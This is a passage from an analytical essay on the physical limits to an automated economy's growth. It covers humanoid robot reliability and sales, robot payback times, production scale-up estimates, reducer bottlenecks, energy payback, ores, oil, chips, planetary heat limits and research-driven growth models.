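Robots do best when they repeat one task at one workstation. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes several trials in Chinese factories. The robotics company PIABOT says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. On a line making seat-belt parts, a G2 tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. Aitu, which makes automated sewing equipment, says its robots successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric 97 percent of the time.

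These are good results, but a factory needs more reliability. After an error-free run of 2,283 tasks, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 760, at 95 percent confidence. At the G2's speed, that would be an error about every 2.7 hours. And if a garment took ten steps, each with a 97 percent success rate, about a quarter of the garments would have at least one failed step.

The humanoid robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (storage crates) at a warehouse in the US state of Georgia, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, told US regulators that the robot handled about 25,000 totes for the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98 percent accuracy. A robot that moved one tote a minute at that accuracy would make a mistake about every 50 minutes, so someone would have to stay nearby to fix the mistakes.

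Many humanoids are also slower than people. BMW has tested Figure AI's robots at its plant in South Carolina, where one model loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. In August, BMW's logistics chief still described humanoids as "slower than humans," according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Aitu's chief executive said in June that its robot worked at 20 to 30 percent of a person's efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). The article also reports that one car factory's humanoids had all gone back to the laboratory for retuning when the reporter visited.

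None of these figures measures how many hours a robot runs between breakdowns. That matters as much as speed to a factory owner, who needs the robot to last for years, and one good eight-hour shift is weak evidence that it will.

### Working in unfamiliar places

Full automation would need robots that can go somewhere new and start work. Figure AI tested this in September 2026 by renting 30 homes near San Francisco and sending in robots running its latest control model, Helix 2.5. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed 56 percent of the trials, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version that was not first trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour completed 9 percent.

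Under the strict scoring described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot got no credit for a partly finished job, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But Figure had already trained the model on these three chores in other places, so the test measured how well the robot could do familiar chores in a new home, not whether it could learn new ones. The robots were also slow at some of the work. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which folding four towels took more than five minutes.

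A broader test gave a much lower success rate. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot control models, covers 18 real-world tasks. The best model, π0.5, completed 12.8 percent of its attempts. People operating the robots by remote control completed every task.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether hardware or software limits robots more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, leans towards software. The remote-control result supports her view, because the same robots did far better when a person controlled them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without new hardware.

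Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks the hardware is inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is still harder for robots than dancing (another case of Moravec's paradox). The benchmark can't settle this part of the disagreement because it only includes tasks that people can do using the robots' current hands, and rewiring an old building might not be one of them.

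### Who buys robots today

Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast, but mostly for purposes other than ordinary work. Companies shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Sellers reports. About 70 percent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Around 30 percent went into real-world work, up from about 16 percent in 2025.

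Few of those robots work in industry. Counterpoint, another research firm, counted about 22,000 shipments in the same six months, with 13 percent going to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots (杨, *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, 2026). Factories already use more than five million conventional industrial robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

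All the humanoid figures are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a worldwide count of 19,100 robots shipped in the half-year, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that gives a figure more than twice as high for China alone.

Some robots are already in paid use. Agility says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, with customers including Amazon and Toyota. Larger plans are often conditional. The logistics company GXO could take up to 1,000 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

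Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Because an automated economy would not need every robot to look like a person, humanoid production is an imperfect measure of how much physical work machines could take over.

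### How quickly a robot pays for itself

A robot that could really replace a worker would pay for itself quickly at today's prices. IDC's revenue figures imply an average of about $29,600 per humanoid, though this includes many small models for shows and classrooms. The time needed to recover the price is

payback in working hours = price / (hourly cost of labour × productivity relative to a person)

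Take a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. If it is as productive as a person, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working round the clock. At half the productivity it needs 2,000 hours, which takes 167 days at 12 hours a day. Both figures leave out maintenance, and other costs can lengthen the payback a great deal:

| Productivity | Hours a day | Extra cost | Payback |
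|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | None | 42 days |
| 50% | 12 | None | 167 days |
| 50% | 12 | One supervisor for every ten robots, at $30 an hour | 208 days |
| 25% | 12 | None | 333 days |
| 50% | 12 | A $500,000 trial, spread over ten robots | 444 days |

The trial cost is the fee Agility charges employers to test Digit in their own operations. It would be a tiny part of the total expense for a company that went on to buy a thousand robots. Aitu says its fabric-handling robot pays for itself in about 18 months.

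A robot has to last long enough to pay for itself. Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Nobody would buy such a machine for ordinary work, even if its estimated labour cost were low.

Computing would at first add up to $10 an hour to costs, Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, based on the price of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. That would lengthen the payback period from six weeks to nine. Todd expects the amount of computing needed to fall about threefold a year, which would make this cost negligible within six years. He also expects robots to become cheaper as output grows. If costs fall by 20 percent with every doubling of output, as they have for solar power, a thousandfold increase in output would cut them by about 90 percent.

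### Lessons from wartime production

With paybacks this short, demand would be enormous, and the limit would be how fast factories could expand. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated this for Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, with ordinary human engineers, managers and workers running the expansion. Their starting point is production in 2025:

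| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend would give about 75 million robots a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that very speculative, because the trend began from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. So far, growth has slowed only a little. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Compared with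 Epoch AI's figure for 2025, that would be a doubling time of about seven months.

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how a sudden jump in demand could affect output. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the shock. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
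| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

The scenario uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. The shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or multiplying by 2.5 each year. The speed-up raises that annual multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

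Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the comparison is too optimistic or too cautious. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, a power that robot companies lack. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any of the goods in the table, so investors would have stronger reasons to solve each problem.

### Factories and reducers

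An estimate based on what factories need is lower. With unlimited money, a new plant in China could open in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but converting a US car factory can take 6 to 10 months. Chinese companies built about 95 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so the Chinese timelines apply to most of today's industry.

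Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Denain and Rivière base this on Agility's factory in Oregon, which they assume will reach 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 90 robots per 1,000 square feet. Their estimate of robots per square foot looks reasonable, if a little high, because a plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September has a planned capacity of about 66 per 1,000 square feet, based on figures in Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

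The staffing estimate looks too low. Denain and Rivière use battery and car plants to estimate that these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. But Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that rate 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that large plants would use labour more efficiently, but even their upper estimate is less than a sixth of that number. A country the size of China would have 800,000 workers available, but hiring and training them would take longer.

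Precision reducers are the parts most likely to run short. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if no other industry used any.

| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for thighs and other load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
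| Cycloidal reducers, often used in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are not an obstacle, because other industries already buy them in huge quantities. Reducers are a constraint even for current plans. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid in California this autumn, and Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That is about a million robots a year, twice as many as could be built with today's world supply of planetary reducers.

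Manufacturers can expand reducer output much more easily than chip output, since the parts don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Those figures assume fairly simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most robots had hands that complex, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same expansion would then support only 1.7 to 5 million robots a year. The robots best able to do an electrician's job could be the hardest to mass-produce, unless better software lets them work with simpler grippers.

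Putting factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière give three ranges for yearly humanoid output by the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and new factories open on schedule.
- Above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because much of 2028 would go into building factories. All three depend on the surge in demand at the end of 2027. IDC's forecast for the actual market is just over 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030.

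The ranges also leave out robots building robots. Capable humanoids could help assemble more robots, make their parts and build new factories, though Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production. If factories made ten million robots a year, one year's output could do the work of 40 million people, roughly a quarter of the US workforce, at Binder's rate of about four full-time workers per robot. Beyond that scale, growth would depend more and more on how fast an automated industry can reproduce itself.

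### From millions to a billion

Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks production could reach a billion robots a year in under five years if car factories switched to making them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, while a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of that capacity by weight could go into robots, factories would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds up to a billion. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and he warns that the supply of some component might limit production.

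Weight is probably the wrong measure. Car plants make about 100 cars a year per 1,000 square feet, nearly the same as Epoch AI's figure for humanoids. By floor space, then, the world's car factories could make only about 80 million robots a year. A billion robots would also need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. One reader of Todd's essay objected that robots are more complex than cars because they need many small, precise joints, and guessed that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

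Todd himself estimates much slower growth if car factories aren't used to build robots. If output doubles every year, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, or 14 starting from this year's likely total. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make growth 2 to 10 times faster than in past expansions.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots in use. The prototype would need all the abilities expected of a person, and the robots that follow would have to be cheap and easy to repair. His timeline is closer to Epoch AI's estimate than it sounds. Suppose that output reaches 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year. The total number built would pass 100 million six to seven years after the surge in demand, which is faster than Lee expects, and a billion after nine to ten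 years, which is at the bottom of his range.

They differ more over when capable robots will first arrive. Epoch AI's scenario assumes the end of 2027, while Lee thinks today's machines are nowhere near his prototype. He agrees with Cotra that output and costs become fairly predictable once mass production is under way. Reliability is harder to forecast. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but reaching 99.99 percent took longer than anyone could predict. If robots that met Lee's standard arrived at the end of 2035, the same production path would lead to a billion of them in about 2045.

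## Can energy, minerals and chips keep up?

More expensive minerals would slow a fully automated economy only slightly, but energy could slow it a great deal. Binder calculates that such an economy could double in about seven months if it ran on fossil fuels, but would need at least 1.4 years on today's solar panels. Better solar technology could remove most of that limit. The effect of advanced chips is harder to judge because the official accounts used in these calculations group chips with other products in broader categories.

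### How fast power systems grow today

The world added about 808 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of generating capacity in 2025. This figure follows from TaiyangNews' *IRENA: Global Solar PV Additions Exceeded 510 GW In 2025*, which reports that 692 GW of new renewable capacity made up 85.6 percent of all additions. *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), implies a world total of about 10,400 GW at the end of 2025, so capacity grew by 8.4 percent.

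Capacity overstates the growth in electricity supply, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often stand still. In China, wind and solar made up 47 percent of capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of the year's electricity, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Electricity demand is a better guide. The forecasts in the table come from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The capacity figures come from Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* for China and, for the United States, from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

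| | Capacity added in 2025 | Demand growth forecast for 2026 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 808 GW | 3.6% | 20 years |
| China | 543 GW | 5.5% | 13 years |
| United States | 53 GW | about 2% | 35 years |

The American figure, the highest since 2002, includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, more than a quarter of it batteries.

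The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects use to rise by about 1,050 TWh a year until 2027. Doubling electricity use in one year would require an increase 27 times as large. Doubling it in two years would require an increase of about 11,800 TWh in the first year, 11 times the expected increase, and a larger one in the second.

These multiples show how far today's industry is from such growth, but not how fast it could expand if it had to. Power companies build for the demand growth they expect, which is a few percent a year. China's generating capacity grew by 16 percent in 2025, fast enough to double in less than five years. Growth slowed to 10.9 percent in the year to October 2026, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), and the average plant ran for 8 percent fewer hours than a year earlier. IRENA's *RE capacity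 highlights 2026* (2026) reports that world solar capacity grew by 27.2 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in 2.9 years. But the IEA expects solar output to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, the same as in 2025, and by a similar amount in 2027, so its percentage growth is falling.

### Queues for turbines and grid connections

People who want to build faster already wait years for equipment. In July 2026 the turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer production capacity by 50 percent by 2030, or about 11 percent a year. It thinks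 high demand for turbines could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

The queue to connect to the grid is longer. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Annual spending on grids would have to rise by half from today's $400 billion by 2030 just to meet ordinary forecasts of demand. But much of this queue isn't due to a shortage of steel or copper. The IEA estimates that the existing grid could take another 750 to 900 GW if projects accepted contracts that let the operator cut them off at busy times. Better equipment and upgraded lines could make room for 450 to 700 GW more.

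Casey Handmer, whose company Terraform Industries works on making fuel from solar power, expects solar to replace gas for new data centres because factories can't make enough gas turbines. In a 2025 interview, *China is killing the US on energy*, Patel asked him how quickly the United States could build its own solar industry. Handmer said that factories could be copied, and that with unlimited money, building the whole supply chain from raw material to finished panel might take two years or less. Patel objected that many of Handmer's predictions assume a wartime effort. This objection is fair for a 2028 forecast, but weaker for a scenario in which a robot repays its cost in weeks and investors compete to build more.

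### Energy payback time

Even with no queues at all, an economy can't grow faster than its energy supply can reproduce itself. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a share f of all energy goes into building more power sources, and their payback time is T years, then

growth rate of energy supply = f / T

A solar farm that takes one year to generate the energy used to build it could therefore grow at a continuous rate of at most 100% a year, doubling in about eight months. If half the electricity went to other uses, doubling would take nearly 17 months. This limit applies no matter how cheap robots, steel and everything else become.

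In a later part of his series, Binder calculated a similar payback time for every industry in the 2017 US accounts. This is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that equipment, counting what its suppliers use. He compared the present economy with one in which electricity replaces all fossil fuels and comes from large solar farms.

| Industry | Payback time today | With electricity from solar farms |
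|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The maximum growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48. Both rates assume full automation and emergency running and leave out buildings and equipment that serve only human workers, which is why the first is higher than the 0.79 given earlier. The electricity row jumps partly because what it measures changes. Today, much of the energy that goes into a power station arrives as fuel, while in the electrified economy all of it has to be electricity. Solar farms also need more capital than today's mix of power stations to produce the same output.

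The real rate for a solar economy would probably be below 0.48. Neither rate allows for construction lags, and by the lag formula given earlier, a half-year lag would reduce 0.48 to about 0.39 and lengthen the doubling time to 1.8 years. In earlier calculations, Binder found that adding batteries to solar power lowers growth substantially. He had assumed four hours of storage, and he agreed when a reader objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Falling prices for panels and batteries would raise the growth rate.

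Even if energy cost nothing, steelworks and machine-tool factories would limit the fossil-fuelled economy's maximum rate to about 1.5, up from 1.15.

### A solar farm designed to multiply

Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass is there to protect them for that long. Since a fast-growing economy does better with cheaper, less durable equipment, Binder designed a solar power system that lasts one year and takes as little energy as possible to make.

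The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, like the sheets farmers spread over soil. Machines would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. Iron-air batteries would supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Including a 1,000-kilometre power line, building the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules of energy for each watt it delivers. One watt is one joule a second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

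Nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build a solar power system goes into cables, converters and power lines, so the distance to the user affects the total more than the panel does. The system takes about four days to generate the energy used to build it if the power is used on site, and 28 days if the power travels 3,000 kilometres.

A payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the factories that make all this, whose cost has little time to spread over many products when growth is fast. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average age of its machines is 1/g. Binder adds the energy cost of factories like this:

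T = 10.4 + 154g

Here T is in days and g is the growth per day. The 154 comes from adding up all the steps in production. For each step, Binder multiplies its direct energy cost, measured in days of the system's output, by the time its machines take to process as much energy as went into building them. For aluminium smelting, those figures are about 3 days and 16 days, and the step contributes 46 of the 154. Since g can be at most 1/T, the fastest growth satisfies

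154g² + 10.4g = 1

which gives 5.4 percent a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. In a separate check with factories as expensive as today's, and no lags, the doubling time is 32 days.

Several parts of the design don't yet exist at the necessary scale. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, which have two thin crystal layers that absorb different colours of light. Laboratory versions have turned 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25 percent for mass-produced panels that survive a year outdoors. The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. Binder designed the system with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also estimated the size and construction time of the factories. Those estimates aren't based on a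 working plant.

The conclusion still holds if the estimates contain large errors. If every production step took ten times as much energy, the same equation would give a doubling time of 81 days. The short lifespan is not a serious problem either. At the original payback time, replacing every panel, cable and battery once a year would use only about 3 percent of the system's output, plus whatever is needed to keep the factories running.

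Energy is therefore unlikely to stop a technically advanced economy from doubling within a year. Other constraints could still stop it from doubling in weeks. Binder's equation covers only energy, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, could be harder to multiply. Someone would also have to develop and mass-produce the new panels first, and until then the economy would have to grow with existing technology.

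Binder chose solar because fossil fuels run out and heat the climate, wind and hydropower are too limited in scale, and nuclear plants take a long time to build. Construction began on just over 12 GW of nuclear reactors in 2025 (Razzouk 2026, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*), while the world installed 511 GW of solar panels.

### Poorer ores

Mining companies generally dig up the best ore first, so growth forces them to use worse deposits. An ore's grade is the share of metal in it. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that

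mining capital per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / grade

Smelting costs stay about the same, because mines first concentrate the ore to a standard quality.

Copper is the most important case. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and equipment. Doubling the world's capital would therefore take about that much again, or 35 years of mining at the present rate.

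| Size of the capital stock | Grade of the next copper ore | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 times |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The pattern probably doesn't hold for ore with less than about 0.1 percent copper. At those grades, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

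Even so, costlier metals would barely affect overall growth. Mining makes up about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment, so if mines needed twice as much equipment, the economy would need only about 4 percent more capital in total. Binder estimates that realistic increases in equipment needs for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would reduce the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77. Iron, the most important metal for machinery and construction, is plentiful. Even if iron mining grew tenfold, each tonne would need at most 1.4 times as much capital.

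Copper is also unlikely to limit growth, because aluminium is a good substitute. An aluminium wire conducts 61 percent as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, but aluminium is only a third as dense, so an aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Its ore is practically unlimited, but smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing copper with aluminium would therefore ease a shortage of copper ore but increase demand for energy.

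Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium, a rare earth element, helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat. Miners find it mixed with larger amounts of other rare earths, so getting enough could mean digging up 50 to 100 times the amount they want and storing or discarding the rest. Motors without rare earths exist, but cheaper ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. One of Binder's readers raised a similar worry about gold and silver. By his own quick estimate, extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder's calculation of metal costs doesn't settle these cases, though robot makers would have strong reasons to use less of any metal that ran short.

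The calculation also assumes that a mine takes no longer to build than a factory. Mining would have to expand enormously in the first few years, and an extra year spent building mines then would hold up everything that needs their metal.

### How long oil would last

Unlike copper, which stays in use, oil is gone once burned. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today.

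Doubling that capital with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including the fuel that vehicles and industry burn in the meantime. That much oil remains, but producing it would take 19 to 27 years at today's rate of 100 million barrels a day. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. Natural gas would last until the capital stock was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer.

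These limits apply only to current methods. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and electric motors can replace most engines. But the limits do make the maximum rate of 1.15 temporary. In Binder's model of the changeover, energy output doubles for the second time about six years after full automation. By then, an economy that still depended on oil would have used most of what was left. It would have to move to solar or nuclear power during those years, and its growth would slow unless these had become much cheaper to build than they are today.

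### Whether chips run short first

Advanced chips use little raw material but need some of the most specialised factories and tools in the world. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series suggested that having to double production of the most advanced chips could be the main limit on expansion, and that doubling it every year might be difficult with current technology.

Binder disagreed. Chips are only a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and he argued that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether more money can speed up such a complex industry, and that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at first. Another reader pointed to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips.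 The machines it requires might be hard to produce quickly, while output of chips with larger features could grow much more easily. Binder conceded that his model might miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a broader industry.

The number of chips and the amount of power needed depend on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's central estimate of 130 workers per server, replacing the entire US workforce would take about 1.3 million servers with eight AI chips each, or 10 million chips, and running them would take 15 GW. Those amounts are manageable, but Binder's figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If each worker took 100 times as much computing, the country would need a billion chips and about 1,500 GW, nearly half the world's current electricity use.

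More efficient software could make up for slow growth in chip production. Suppose chip output grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the economy doubles every year. After four years, the economy would be 16 times as large but chip output only 2.9 times as large, so each AI worker would have less than a fifth as much computing power. If the computing needed for a given task fell threefold a year, as Todd expects, it would fall 81-fold over those four years, far more than necessary. If software stopped improving, chips would limit growth within a year or two, unless the economy had started with far more of them than it needed.

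Handmer thinks chips already matter more than power for AI companies. He doubts that a lack of solar panels would ever delay a data centre, and electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI model, so companies can afford to pay much more for it. His view supports the reader's concern about the early years. Binder's case is stronger for steady growth later on, once the makers of lithography machines have had time to expand with the rest of the economy. Until then, a shortage of chips could limit the number of AI workers and robots, even if steel and electricity are plentiful.

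### Land, heat and climate

Carbon dioxide emissions would become a problem before coal ran out. Power stations emit about 13.9 billion tonnes a year, according to the IEA. If electricity output doubled three times with the same mix of fuels, they would emit 111 billion tonnes a year.

Solar power avoids most of those emissions but needs land. Binder's thin panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying all the energy the world uses today, about 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), would take 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden or 0.3 percent of the world's land. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 TW, or about 330 times present use. Energy use would reach that limit after only a little more than eight doublings, and five doublings would already cover a tenth of all land. The panels' materials could run short sooner,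 since at about 100 TW the design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could do without caesium.

Nuclear fission or fusion would need much less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, explains what this would do to the planet. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If people add heat from fuel or nuclear reactions, the surface has to warm up until it radiates that away too. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

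temperature after / temperature before = (1 + added heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

with temperature measured from absolute zero. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew at a continuous rate of 0.15 a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. At one doubling a year, it would take about 14 years.

The Earth would become uninhabitable long before that. By the same formula, about 1,700 TW of added heat, or between six and seven doublings of today's energy use, would warm the planet by one degree. The true limit is probably lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Solar panels add much less heat than reactors, since most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway.

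If it doubled every year, an economy on the Earth's surface would have less than a decade before land or heat stopped its energy use from growing. Greater efficiency would add little time for basic materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows, so perfect efficiency would make room for one more doubling. Goods and services that take little energy, such as software, could keep growing after that.

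## How much faster would automated research make growth?

Automated research could add a few percentage points to growth, or it could make growth accelerate until it reaches a physical limit. The outcome depends mostly on whether better technology produces more researchers. Binder's estimate of a doubling time of about a year assumes only known production methods, so gains from research would make growth faster still. Research could matter even more before full automation, when long-run growth in income per person still has to come from technology.

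### The equation for producing ideas

Most of this work starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, the basis of semi-endogenous growth models:

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (roughly the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. A common value is 0.75, at which 100 times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The right value for AI may be closer to 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a study that attributes about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of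 an AI model would all be equally able, so adding more of them would not lower the average.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. People tend to find the easy ones first, and nobody can discover the same thing twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Across the whole economy, research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. At those values, each time technology doubles, maintaining the same rate of advance takes about nine times as much research effort.

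Technology grows steadily when the rise in S^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which gives

long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

If research effort has grown by 4 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, λ/β is one quarter. If AI raised the growth of research effort to 25 percent a year, technology growth would eventually rise to about 6 percent a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 3, it would reach only about 3 percent after ten years and 5 percent after twenty, when research effort would be almost 90 times its original size. In the Solow model, with capital's share at one third, technology growth of 6 percent would raise output per worker by about 9 percent a year, still far below explosive growth.

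### When better technology makes more researchers

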